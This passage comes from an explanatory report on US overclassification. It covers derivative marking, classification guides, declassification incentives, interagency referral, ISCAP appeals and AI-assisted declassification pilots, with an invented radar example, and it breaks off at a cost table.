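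Habit also affected how long documents stayed secret. President Reagan's 1982 order let classifiers write on a document that the originating agency would decide when to declassify it, instead of giving a date. By 1992, the commission reported, 95% of newly classified documents carried this marking. President Clinton's 1995 order abolished it, but more than a year later it still appeared on nearly every National Security Agency intelligence report that the commission's staff examined. The agency was still using the marking because it had delayed changes to its computers to save money by making them all at once. An agency can therefore keep overclassifying because its routine is expensive to change, even if it doesn't want to hide anything.

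### Connelly and Schoenfeld on whether secrecy became an end in itself

The historian Matthew Connelly makes a stronger claim in *The Declassification Engine* (2023), which draws on computer analysis of millions of declassified documents. In his account, as the Hoover Institution's *The Declassification Engine* puts it, the power to decide what to keep secret "proved too tempting to give up" after the Second World War. He argues that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, always served both to win the war and to let a few officials act without interference from Congress, and that this power became "an end in itself". Later, he writes, Pentagon officials leaked exaggerated estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles to get more money for weapons. Publishers Weekly's *The Declassification Engine* quotes his conclusion that the growth of secrecy served people "who wanted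 to avoid democratic accountability".

In *Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification?*, Gabriel Schoenfeld (2023) replied that Connelly overstates the case. The Manhattan Project needed extraordinary secrecy because the United States was racing Nazi Germany for the bomb, and Soviet spies still penetrated it. Before spy planes and satellites, analysts could not be sure how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, and Moscow tried to make its bomber fleet look larger. Schoenfeld attributes the high estimates of Soviet forces mostly to fear and prudence. Connelly partly blames Pearl Harbor on excessive secrecy. Schoenfeld accepts that secrecy slowed the flow of intelligence, but earlier leaks about American codebreaking had also led Japan to tighten its codes.

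Schoenfeld agrees with Connelly that officials have often used secrecy to cover up blunders, incompetence and embarrassment, and says that Connelly documents this well. They disagree about whether this is the system's main purpose. Schoenfeld's examples show that secrecy often began for good reasons, but Connelly could accept this and still argue that it continued after those reasons no longer applied.

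VENONA is a better test of whether officials valued secrecy for its own sake. The Soviet Union knew of the project by 1948, yet the National Security Agency did not begin releasing the messages until 1995. Two government historians judged that continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, when any codebreaking advantage seemed too valuable to risk. That reason is much weaker for the years after the project ended in 1980. But the delay does not prove that officials valued secrecy for its own sake, since habit and the lack of any reward for release would have produced the same result.

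### The commission's recommendations

The commission's main proposal was a law that would set the principles of classification and leave the details to the president. Officials could have classified information only if there was a "demonstrable need" to protect it for national security, and they would have had to consider the public benefit of disclosure. The law would also have put into statute the existing rule that information should not be classified if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. It would have given agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

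Secrecy would last no more than ten years unless the agency certified that, given current risks, the information still needed protection. After 30 years, the agency would have to release the information unless it could show that doing so would harm a person or an ongoing government activity. In the invented radar example, the Navy would have had to reconsider the 2012 report in 2022. If the Navy had scrapped the radar in 2020, the finding could have become public 15 years before its original date of 2037. The 30-year deadline was later than the 25-year deadline in Clinton's order, but it allowed fewer exceptions.

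The commission also proposed a national declassification center, preferably at the National Archives. Agencies would keep control over what to release, but would give the center guidance so that its staff could review records for them. This followed from the diagnosis that agencies neglect declassification because it is not their main job, whereas making records available is central to the work of the Archives. Other recommendations included:

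- a single oversight office, independent of the agencies that classify;
- written justifications for original classification decisions;
- the names of derivative classifiers on the documents they mark;
- a directive from the director of central intelligence to limit the use of "sources and methods" as a reason for secrecy.

Even supporters had doubts about a law. Combest warned that Congress might weaken it until it did little more than create an illusion of progress. Aftergood pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets for declassification, yet hundreds of millions of pages had piled up. The commission expected no sudden change, but thought a law would give officials grounds to refuse needless classification and supervisors grounds to question it. Moynihan and Helms introduced a bill in May 1997, but according to Blanton (2016), in *National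 Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, most of what the commission recommended never happened.

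## How one classification decision spreads to many documents

The Moynihan Commission wanted officials to justify original classification decisions in writing, but nearly all classified documents come from people repeating an earlier decision. The fiscal 2017 totals in ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* come to about 840 of these derivative decisions for each original one. One mistake can therefore spread to many documents whose writers had no part in the original decision.

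### One marking in four documents

In the invented radar example, an analyst working on a 2014 budget memo followed a Navy guide and marked the radar's detection range Secret until 2037. The radar's price was unclassified. Suppose the same paragraph of the memo says that new display screens for the radar will cost $3 million. *Identification and Markings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, ordinarily calls for one marking per paragraph, so the analyst correctly marks the whole paragraph Secret. Three later writers reuse the $3 million figure without the range.

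| Document | What the writer works from | Why the price carries a Secret marking | Secret until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget memo, 2014 | The Navy guide | The range is in the same paragraph | 2037 |
| Briefing, 2016 | The memo, and an intelligence report that stays secret until 2041 | The memo's paragraph was Secret | 2041 |
| Email chain, 2018 | The briefing | The briefing's sentence was Secret | 2041 |
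| Training handout, 2020 | A printed page of the email chain, with no dates on it | The email was Secret | 2045 |

The error occurs in the briefing, whose author copies only the sentence about the screens but keeps the memo's marking. As a result, the price alone is now secret, although nobody decided that it should be. The author also uses the later of the two sources' declassification dates.

In 2018 an officer quotes the sentence in an email, and eleven colleagues reply, mostly to arrange a meeting. Each reply must carry the whole chain's marking and date, even if the new text is harmless. The colleagues can label their own sentences unclassified, but each message as a whole remains Secret.

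The person writing the handout would normally copy the declassification date from her source. If the source doesn't have one, she must set the date 25 years after the source was written or, if she can't tell when that was, 25 years after the day she is writing. The price of the screens therefore stays secret until 2045, eight years longer than the radar's real weakness.

A writer who copies from a single source keeps its declassification date, so the date changes only when the writer combines sources, has no date to copy or makes a mistake. One likely mistake is to count 25 years from the date of each new document. In an internal notice in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, the National Security Agency told staff not to do this and to use November 23, 2029, which was 25 years after the date of the agency's classification manual.

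The latest-date rule can also undo original classifiers' efforts to keep classification periods short. In fiscal 2017 they chose ten years or less in 66% of their decisions, up from 30% the year before. If a writer picked three sources at random from that year's decisions, the chance that all three were set at ten years or less would be about 29%. With five sources, the chance would be about 13%. Classification levels spread less easily than dates because each paragraph is marked with its own level, while the whole document has a single date line.

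### Why nobody corrects the error

The person who wrote the briefing could have checked the guide and found no entry for the price. But checking takes time, and if she wrongly removed the marking, a security officer could trace the spill to her. She can justify keeping the marking by pointing to the memo.

Later writers have less information about why something was classified, because a derivative document does not repeat the original reason. The briefing cites "multiple sources" and should have a list of them attached, but a missing list was the most common fault ISOO found when it inspected documents in fiscal 2024. The officer who writes the email must cite the briefing rather than its sources, so anyone who doubts that the price is secret has to trace the classification back one document at a time.

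The author of the handout could formally challenge the marking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, she only has to ask in writing why the information is classified. The agency should answer within 60 days, and if it hasn't after 120, she can go to ISCAP. But the price stays classified in the meantime, so a handout she needs next week would go out with the old marking. Even if she won, someone would still have to find the briefing and the emails and re-mark them. In fiscal 2017, the six main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, reported a total of only three formal challenges, not counting informal questions, which the rules encourage.

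The duty to copy markings also has a good purpose. If every writer could decide afresh whether the detection range needed protection, one careless writer could reveal it. The rule works well when the first marking is right. But in the radar example, the briefing's author had no easy way to tell which part of a paragraph marked Secret needed protection.

### What a derivative decision counts

Summarizing a secret memo counts as a derivative decision, but photocopying it does not, according to the State Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Email replies can count too, so in the radar example the price of one set of screens could add more than a dozen decisions to the Navy's total.

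The fiscal 2017 total of 49 million therefore measures marking activity, and the number of separate secrets is surely much smaller. The total is also an estimate, which ISOO found increasingly hard to verify. The office considered the count of original decisions more exact because fewer people make them. The figure of 840 is not the average number of times writers reuse an original decision, since a writer in 2017 might be relying on a decision from 1995.

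The ratio varies greatly by level.

| Level | Original decisions, fiscal 2017 | Derivative decisions, fiscal 2017 (estimated) | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,398 | 9,615,440 | about 6,900 |
| Secret | 48,056 | 36,115,335 | about 750 |
| Confidential | 9,047 | 3,710,737 | about 410 |

Top Secret accounted for about 2% of original decisions but 19% of derivative ones. Overclassification could explain some of the gap, because a new document takes the highest classification level of anything in it. But intelligence agencies may simply write many Top Secret reports under guides that are years old. The totals are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

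### How agencies write guides

A writer with a good guide does not have to rely on an old document's markings. Agencies must add original decisions to their guides as soon as practicable. A guide must list the classified facts, their levels, their declassification dates and a reason for classification, but it has to list unclassified facts only "when useful". The Defense Department, which has most of the government's guides, updated its instructions for writing them in *DoDM 5200.45* (2025).

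An official who writes a classification guide has a stronger reason to lean toward secrecy than someone who marks a single document. Suppose an official is deciding whether the Navy guide should list "maintenance information" as Secret, and the Navy will write 1,000 documents on maintenance, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of revealing something harmful. If the official leaves the item out, the chance that at least one document does harm is about 63%, and investigators may then ask why the guide did not cover it. If the official includes the item, the Navy will needlessly classify about 999 documents, and probably nobody will blame the official.

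The public would instead leave the item out. The earlier model assigns a loss of 20 units to a harmful release and 10 to needless secrecy, so the expected loss is 20 units from leaving the item out and about 9,990 from including it. A narrower entry, such as "dates when the radar is off", might serve both the author and the public, but the author would have to work out in advance which maintenance facts are dangerous and revise the entry as the radar changed.

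This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how broad guides are. ISOO did find that eight of the nine guides it examined in fiscal 2024, from the Commerce and State Departments and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, failed at least one requirement. Two lacked a signature or did not name the right official. One did not properly specify when information should be declassified. Two did not give a level for every item, which leaves users to guess, and a user who fears blame will guess high. Three were too vague, as described earlier. Nine guides are too few to represent more than 2,000, and a missing signature does not by itself make anyone overclassify.

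A sound guide also doesn't help if employees don't use it. At one agency that ISOO inspected, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees interviewed knew that it existed. None of the agency's four officials with original classification authority had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. At another agency, several people with the authority had not used it in over a decade and maintained no guide. For comparison, the 1,867 officials who held the authority in fiscal 2017 made an average of 31 original decisions each that year.

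ISOO concluded that many officials with original classification authority do not need it. They add no new secrets if they don't use it, and their agencies mostly read other agencies' classified information and produce little of their own. But these officials are also responsible for maintaining classification guides and answering challenges, so an employee who doubts a marking may have to ask someone who hasn't made an original classification decision in years.

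### What the guidance reviews achieved

The 2009 order required agencies to check their guides systematically for the first time, through the Fundamental Classification Guidance Review. Agencies must repeat the review at least every five years to see whether each guide still fits current circumstances and meets the standards for classification. They must also look at recent decisions to see whether people apply the guides as intended. The Federation of American Scientists hoped at the time that the reviews would eliminate many obsolete classification requirements.

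The figures for the first round come from the National Archives, and those for the second from ISOO's report for fiscal 2017.

| Round | Agencies | Guides examined | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 | 3,103 | 869 canceled or consolidated (28%) |
| 2017 | 21 | 2,865 | 221 canceled and 533 consolidated (26% together), 14 new |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Review Yields Reduction in Scope of Secrecy* (2011) reported that the Defense Department had already canceled 82 of the first 648 classification guides it examined, and called this a real reduction in what officials could classify. By the end of the review, the department had canceled more than 400 of its roughly 2,000 guides, and officials could no longer use the canceled guides to justify classification markings. But in a later commentary, *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results*, the group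 was unsure how much the changes mattered.

Canceling a guide to a program that ended years ago changes little if nobody was using the guide. The National Security Agency's report on its 2012 review listed 170 current guides and 359 documents that were obsolete, superseded or unofficial. Removing those 359 documents makes the right guide easier to find, but it may not make any current facts public.

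Consolidation is even harder to interpret, because the merged guides could cover exactly the same secrets as the old ones. The 2017 round ended with 2,154 active guides, which implies that agencies merged the 533 consolidated guides into about 29. The CIA (2012) had only one comprehensive guide before its review, so counting guides could hardly show whether the review had reduced secrecy.

The gains may also have been temporary. As few as 2,234 guides remained after the first round, yet five years later a smaller group of agencies had 2,865 to examine. Derivative decisions fell by 10% in fiscal 2017, but the second round finished only in June of that year. ISOO could not tell whether the fall was the start of a trend. Agencies also conduct the reviews themselves and need to consult outside experts only "to the extent practicable". In the third round, ODNI (2022), which oversees the intelligence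 agencies, reported that it had evaluated its policies and training and updated its guides. Under the five-year rule, the next round is due in 2027.

The most useful change may have been to the content of guides. In 2017 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, merged all its guides into one. Its entries explain why a fact needs protection, what damage its release could do, and how to write about the subject without revealing anything classified. The writing advice would have helped the woman who wrote the radar briefing, who needed to know that she could mention the screens if she left out the range.

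### Software that suggests markings

Many agencies use software that adds markings to emails and documents. A typical tool offers prefilled entries for each level and for the usual sources, and builds the marking from the user's choices. ISOO recommends such tools and believes they help users avoid both overclassification and spills. In fiscal 2017 it found fewer marking errors at agencies that used marking tools and templates. But those agencies also had quality checks and better self-inspections, so the tools may not be the only reason. The tools are also better suited to fixing a missing source line than to determining whether a fact is sensitive. Neither ISOO's belief nor its 2017 finding shows whether the tools lead people to choose higher or lower levels.

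Some default settings raise classification levels. If a database cannot determine the correct marking for a search result, the result must show the highest level of anything in the database. Classified chat rooms likewise had to display the highest level their system allowed, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional requirements* (2010). To keep these markings from spreading, database results with a default marking must carry a warning that nobody may use them as a source for derivative classification. Users should consult the classification guide instead, so the safeguard depends on their knowing where to find it.

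The Defense Department wants to automate more of the process. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small first deployment was due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. An August notice to industry attributed outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent overclassification to the existing manual process. By late November the department was rolling out a new system for classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

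A single reference could make errors much easier to correct, because an official could change one entry and every later writer would see the new version. But overly broad entries would also be applied more consistently than they are now. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification, but might also misclassify information faster.

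The software's results would depend on what it treats as correct. A tool that checked each sentence against the Navy guide would find no entry for the price of the display screens, while one that learned from past markings would find that price in four documents, marked Secret each time. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use.

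## Why releasing a secret is harder than making one

In the invented radar example, one division head made the detection range secret in 2012, and later writers copied her marking without asking anyone. Releasing the range takes much more agreement. A Navy reviewer must clear it, and every other agency with information in the report must clear its own part. Any of them can withhold information.

### The reviewer's choice

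Suppose a reviewer reads the radar report in 2036, a year before its automatic release. She can make the same two mistakes as the division head, but her incentives favor secrecy even more strongly. In 2012 the Navy had some reason to leave information unclassified, because port commanders and contractors could use it more easily. By 2036 the radar is obsolete and nobody in the Navy needs the report. The historian who wants it works elsewhere and will never learn the reviewer's name. In the earlier model, her personal penalty for needless secrecy, k, is therefore close to zero, so she prefers to withhold the report even when the chance of harm is close to zero.

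If releasing the range does harm, the file shows which reviewer cleared it. If she withholds it, she can cite an exemption, and probably nobody will check. A requester who objects must appeal to the Navy and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, and the reviewer may have retired before the panel rules.

Her decision should get easier as the secret ages, because most secrets become less dangerous over time. Suppose the chance that releasing the range would do harm was 40% in 2012 and is 2% in 2036. On the earlier illustrative figures, the public would now want it released, since 2% is far below its threshold of 33%, but a reviewer whose threshold is close to zero would still withhold it.

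The 25-year rule counters this caution by automatically declassifying records unless the agency acts. Agencies respond by reviewing the records beforehand, so the rule also serves as a deadline for finding what to withhold.

### Exemptions and page-by-page review

Reviewers go through old records page by page, and sensitive files line by line. In a pass-fail review, they either release a whole record or withhold all of it, so one sentence about a human source can keep forty harmless pages secret. The PIDB's *Transforming Classification Vision* describes a future system without pass-fail reviews, in which reviewers black out only the sensitive passages. Without better tools, such redaction takes more work per record.

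To get ISCAP's approval for its exemptions, an agency must submit a declassification guide and describe the damage that early release of each item would do. Original classifiers don't have to describe the damage in writing. The criteria tighten again at 50 and 75 years. But the panel approves kinds of information, not individual pages, and a reviewer can later defend withholding a page by matching it to an entry in the guide.

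ISOO's August 2026 list of exemptions covers 32 organizations, counting military commands and parts of departments separately. Eight, including the Army and the Navy, may use all nine grounds for exemption at 25 years. Seven, including the US Mint, hold exemptions that last beyond 75 years. Of the 31 approved guides, 21 date from 2018 or 2019, so many reviewers rely on judgments about damage that are seven or eight years old.

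### The arithmetic of referral

A reviewer should refer a record to another agency only if that agency has an exemption that could cover its information. If she is unsure, referral is safer for her because it takes her little effort and passes the decision to someone else. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026) describes referral as slow and labor-intensive, and favors written waivers partly because they give each reviewer less discretion over whether to refer.

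A record may also be referred to more than one agency. The National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records on its own authority, so it sends them back to the agency that created them, which may send portions to several others. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames these referrals for much of the delay in releasing historical records, which can last decades. It adds that the State Department often approves a document for release but the CIA then insists on keeping it secret.

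Even if each agency is fairly willing to release records, the chance that all of them agree falls quickly as the number of agencies grows. If four agencies each independently have a 90% chance of clearing a record, the chance that all four clear it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With five agencies at 80% each, it is about 33%.

| Agencies that must agree | Records that pass if each agency clears 90% | Records that pass if each agency clears 80% |
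|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |

These rates are illustrative, and agencies' decisions are not really independent. If four agencies all objected to the same tenth of the records, 90% would pass, but only 60% would if each objected to a different tenth. An objection does not always block a whole record, since reviewers can black out one agency's paragraph and release the rest.

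Each agency's error rate can look reasonable even when the combined rate is poor. If each of four agencies wrongly objects to one harmless record in twenty, together they hold something back in about 19% of harmless records.

Referral has a good purpose, because a Navy reviewer may not realize that a dull sentence about a foreign harbor could identify a CIA source. The case for consulting the CIA is strong when the source could still be alive, but weak when the information is old and routine.

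The State Department has given up some of its claims on routine information. Since June 2026, other agencies have been able to release its Confidential information from 2006 or earlier without asking it, with exceptions that include information from confidential sources, references to members of royal families and material on certain nuclear negotiations. If five agencies must all approve a record's release and each clears 80% of records, 33% would pass. Removing one agency would raise that share to 41%.

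### The people who review records

Agencies told ISOO that the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees worked mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024.

| Task | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act requests | 539 | 39% |
| Automatic declassification | 390 | 28% |
| Mandatory declassification review | 97 | 7% |
| Court cases | 72 | 5% |
| Prepublication review of employees' writing | 58 | 4% |
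| Systematic review | 45 | 3% |
| ISCAP appeals | 23 | 2% |
| All other tasks | 160 | 12% |

Information requests, mandatory reviews and ISCAP appeals take up nearly half of this work. What agencies review therefore depends heavily on what people ask for, and a file that nobody knows about has to wait for the 25-year rule.

If agencies still make about 49 million derivative classification decisions a year, that is roughly 35,000 for each of these employees, or about 140 per working day. This overstates their workload, because many of those decisions concern emails and drafts that will never enter the Archives. But marking a document can take seconds, while clearing it for release may require several agencies to read every page.

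### Appeals

In fiscal 2024, ISCAP received 34 new appeals over mandatory declassification reviews and decided 14. It closed another 44 because they did not meet its requirements or the requester withdrew them. The backlog shrank by 24, and at that pace clearing the roughly 1,200 pending appeals would take about 50 years. Without the closures, the backlog would have grown.

The 14 decisions covered 436 pages, or about 19 pages a year for each of the 23 full-time-equivalent staff who worked on ISCAP cases, although some of their time went to appeals that the panel had not yet decided. The panel released at least part of most of the documents. Two of the decided appeals had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. One concerned papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961, which had been entirely secret until ISCAP released them in full.

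Requesters can't easily predict when the panel will hear their appeals. It chooses cases by weighing several factors instead of taking the oldest first, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024).

More than half of the cases on ISCAP's docket are there because agencies missed their deadlines, according to ISOO. A requester can go to ISCAP if an agency has not answered a request within a year or an internal appeal within 180 days. An agency that doesn't want to release a record can therefore ignore the request and leave the requester in a queue that may last a decade. Staff shortages probably cause many of the delays, but the requester still faces the same wait.

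The deadlines are stricter for requesters than for agencies. In August 2021, someone using MuckRock, a website for filing records requests, appealed to the FBI. The FBI had not answered after 180 days, and the requester then had 60 days to go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel did not receive the case until December 19, 2023, and rejected it as too late in a letter dated the next day (ISCAP, 2023).

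In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* allowed ISCAP to vote to send overdue cases back to the agencies for expedited review. An agency that missed the one-year deadline gets another year from the date it is notified, and one that missed the 180-day deadline gets another 180 days. The cases stay on the docket in the meantime. ISCAP's staff will track the agencies' progress, but the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

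If agencies resolved 600 of the 1,200 cases this way, the rest would still take 25 years at the fiscal 2024 pace, and some requesters would appeal again after a refusal. The notice's rules on precedent may matter more. They require agencies to revise their classification and declassification guides to reflect ISCAP's rulings and to consider those rulings in their own reviews, much as LLRX had recommended in 2024. The panel will also look for cases in which one ruling on a type of information could settle many appeals. A single decision could then have the effect of dozens, provided agencies apply it to records whose requesters never appealed.

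### The 9/11 Commission's records

The 9/11 Commission's records took more than two decades to release, even though the commission wanted them public. Shortly before it dissolved in 2004, it urged the Archivist of the United States to make them available as fully as possible. But neither the commission nor the Archivist had the power to declassify them, as the Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) explains. The commission wanted most of its material opened in 2009, but Reuters' *National Archives Sits on 9/11 Commission Records* found in 2011 that the vast majority was still sealed.

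The PIDB concentrated on a collection of interviews with senior officials and a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report prepared for the president, had included about al Qaeda and related topics in the three years before the attacks. The board chose the summary partly because reviewing all the underlying briefs would have involved many sensitive records at several agencies.

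Progress was slow even with high-level support. A researcher's appeal for the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney had a 2012 case number, according to The Black Vault's *9/11 Commission Interview with President George W. Bush*, but ISCAP did not release a redacted version until November 2022. President Biden directed the release of the summary in 2021, and the PIDB appealed to ISCAP for it in 2022. Agencies were still reviewing it in February 2026.

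On June 30, 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board (2026) asked President Trump to give both sets priority. The National Security Council then told ISCAP to review them. The summary and five interviews, with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer, became public on September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The board's announcement, *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), did not list the commission's interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Gore among those released. On the same day, the CIA published 71 items from the President's Daily Brief, including more than 100 pages of analysis new to the public.

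The release came less than eleven weeks after the board's letter, following 22 years of waiting. This probably overstates how fast the review was, because agencies had been working on the summary since at least 2021 and its contents had become less sensitive. But a 7,000-word document does not take years to read, and more likely the White House's interest and the anniversary made it harder for the agencies to keep delaying. The Moynihan Commission found the same pattern in the 1990s. Outside pressure had prompted every large release it described.

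Most old records have no such anniversary or advocate. According to ClearanceJobs, the PIDB's chair, Mark Angelson, said at a public meeting in January 2026 that "even beyond 9/11, the system is badly broken".

### AI-assisted review

The State Department turned to AI because it expected more diplomatic cables than its staff could review. In a pilot that began in 2022, it trained a machine-learning model on reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model sorted cables into those the department could release, those it had to protect, and those the model could not place with confidence. The American Historical Association stresses that such a model categorizes text without understanding it.

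Officials gave slightly different figures for how often the model agreed with human reviewers on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. One quoted in Government Executive (2023) said about 96%, while an official in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* said 97% to 99%. At those rates, the model's decisions would have differed from the reviewers' on about 800 to 3,100 cables. Both accounts put the saving in staff time or manual review at around 60%. The department then used the model on the 1998 cables and had reviewed 450,000 cables this way by June 2024.

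A model can agree with past reviewers and still be wrong. If the reviewers were too cautious, a model trained to imitate them will make the same overcautious decisions faster. The overall agreement rate also does not show whether the model released things that people would have withheld or the reverse.

Other agencies have followed. In July 2025, the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools for speeding up declassification, but the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives no accuracy figures for them. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security in Maryland was testing models on real data in 2025. For public records requests, the Justice Department is using tools from Veritone and the Interior Department is using tools from Microsoft, according to Yildirim's *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*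 (2026).

The Department of Health and Human Services is testing an AI system that proposes redactions for records requests. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* reports that the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, with an error rate below 5%. On the pages that people checked by hand, it had missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. HHS gave no separate figure for needless redactions. These requests do not usually involve national security secrets, but the choice of figures reflects the same imbalance, with more attention given to information released by mistake than to information withheld needlessly.

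HHS requires human analysts to approve every redaction the system suggests. At ten seconds each, approving that batch would take about 413 hours, roughly 50 times as long as the system needed to produce it. Analysts could save time by approving suggestions without really checking them, but then the human review would add little.

Faster tools do not change the incentives of the person who signs off on a release. They might make her bolder, because she can share the blame for a bad release with the software. But if the software recommends withholding a page and she releases it anyway, any harm will look like her fault alone. This gives her more reason to overrule a suggestion to release than one to withhold. *Automating Classification* (2023), from a workshop held by NPEC, a nonproliferation research group, raised the related question of whether agencies must change their culture before digital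 tools can help.

The State Department's approach avoids part of this problem. People review the cables the model can't sort, but only a random sample of the rest. Officials accept a small error rate for a whole batch, so reviewers don't have to answer for each cable. The approach suits cables, which are numerous, fairly uniform and similar to the examples the model learned from. It would be riskier for mixed files containing several agencies' secrets.

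Other agencies would still have to consent, because the model learned only what the State Department wants to protect. Suppose a batch takes ten weeks to review and then a year to come back from other agencies. Cutting the review time by 60% would shorten the whole process only from 62 weeks to 56.

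## What the government counts and spends on secrecy

Agencies appear to create classified documents much faster than they release old ones, but it is hard to tell how much faster or whether the gap is growing. From 1980 until fiscal 2017, agencies reported to ISOO each year how many classification decisions they had made. ISOO then stopped asking, and the spending figures it still collects vary too much to show a trend.

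### The counts since 1997

The table uses the decision counts ISOO first published for each year. The earliest are from its *FY 1997 Report to the President*, *2001 Annual Report* and *Report to the President 2004*. The 2014 counts are from Price (2015), *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*.

| Fiscal year | Officials with original classification authority | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
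|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4,010 | 158,788 | 6.4 million |
| 2001 | 4,132 | 260,678 | 32.8 million |
| 2004 | 4,007 | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
| 2014 | 2,276 | 46,800 | 77.5 million |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 | 49.4 million |
| 2024 | 1,661 | No count | No count |

Original decisions, the more exact of the two counts, fell 98% between fiscal 1987 and fiscal 2016, from just over two million (ISOO, *FY 1987 Report to the President*) to a record low of 39,240. FAS (2017) welcomed the fall but warned that it "cannot bear too much interpretive weight".

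Classification guides are one reason a fall in original decisions may not mean less secrecy. Suppose Navy engineers write 20 reports a year that mention a radar's range. If the division head decides each time that the range is secret, she makes 20 original decisions a year. If she puts the range in a guide instead, she makes one original decision in the first year and none afterwards. The 20 reports are still secret, but they now count as derivative decisions.

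The number of officials with original classification authority is also a poor measure of secrecy. It fell 38% in fiscal 2009, from 4,109 to 2,557, but the number of original classification decisions fell only 10%. The next year the number of officials fell again, while decisions rose 23%. Many of the officials who lost the authority had probably rarely used it.

Agencies also report how many pages they declassify. The total fell from 31.4 million in fiscal 2008 to 19.9 million in 2012, then rose to 46.0 million in 2017. A rise may simply mean that more old records have reached their 25-year deadline, so the share of reviewed pages that agencies release is a better guide to reviewers' caution. That share was 61% in 2008, 44% in 2012 and 55% in 2017, though it also depends on which records are reviewed. These totals exclude mandatory declassification reviews. ISOO did not publish page totals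 for those in 2017 because some agencies had counted pages and others had counted documents.

### How agencies produced the figures

Every year, agencies reported their classification decisions on NARA's *Standard Form 311* (2016). They counted original decisions at each level, separating those lasting ten years or less from those lasting longer. Large departments had to gather the numbers from many offices. For example, Army headquarters collects the form from all its commands and sends ISOO a single report, according to the U.S. Army's *Agency Security Classified Management Program Data, Standard Form (SF) 311 Reporting Requirements*.

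Agencies estimated how many derivative classification decisions they made, and ISOO's 2004 report included guidance on sampling. Suppose a Navy command counts the classified documents its staff write in two weeks, finds 3,000, and multiplies by 26 to get 78,000 for the year. If 1,000 of those documents were extra emails from a one-time exercise, the yearly estimate counts them as 26,000.

Later corrections could turn a reported increase into a decrease. ISOO first reported that derivative decisions had risen 44% in fiscal 2001, to 32.8 million. The tables in its 2017 report give 20.9 million for that year, which would be a fall of 8%.

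The largest jump came in fiscal 2009, when derivative decisions rose from 23.2 million to 54.7 million. Top Secret decisions rose more than fivefold, from 3.5 million to 19.1 million. Agencies probably changed what they counted, for example by including more emails and other electronic messages. Officials are unlikely to have become so much more cautious in a single year, especially since original decisions fell. In fiscal 2015 the total fell by 32%, according to the National Coalition for History, and that drop is also too sudden to be good evidence of a change in behavior.

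A change in how one department counts can shift the government's total. The Defense Department accounted for 65% of classification activity in fiscal 1997, so a new counting method that raised its figure by 20% would have raised the total by 13%, even if nobody had classified an extra document.

### Why the counts stopped

ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the count in September 2018. His memo to agencies, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018), waived both Standard Form 311 and the form on which agencies estimated their security costs. Agencies still had to report on their self-inspections. He called the waiver the first step in a multiyear effort to develop "accurate and objective" reporting.

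ISOO's report for fiscal 2017 attributed the problems with the derivative estimates partly to agencies' mix of paper and electronic records. But it noted that many agencies used the same method every year, so some trends were visible even if the totals were wrong. The report also recommended a better way to measure how well the classification system was working.

The next annual report, for fiscal 2018, left out total costs, original classification decisions, formal challenges and the number of pages reviewed for declassification, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). ISOO planned to introduce a new questionnaire in fiscal 2020 but postponed it to fiscal 2021 and waived the old forms again.

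The report for fiscal 2024, which ISOO (2025) published in September 2025, was still the latest in early December 2026. It gives the number of officials with original classification authority and the number of staff who work on declassification, but not the number of classification decisions.

ISOO had a reasonable case for dropping the derivative estimates, because a precise-looking total that nobody can check can mislead people. It had a weaker case for dropping the more exact count of original decisions, because it had described that count as one of the few measures that showed any restraint in classification.

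### What secrecy costs

ISOO published the cost of classification in separate reports starting with fiscal 1995, then in its annual reports starting with fiscal 2013. Agencies estimated that they spent $18.39 billion on security classification in fiscal 2017, $1.5 billion more than the year before. Contractors spent an estimated $1.49 billion on top of the agencies' total.

| Government spending, fiscal 2017 | Amount | Share |
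|---|---|---|
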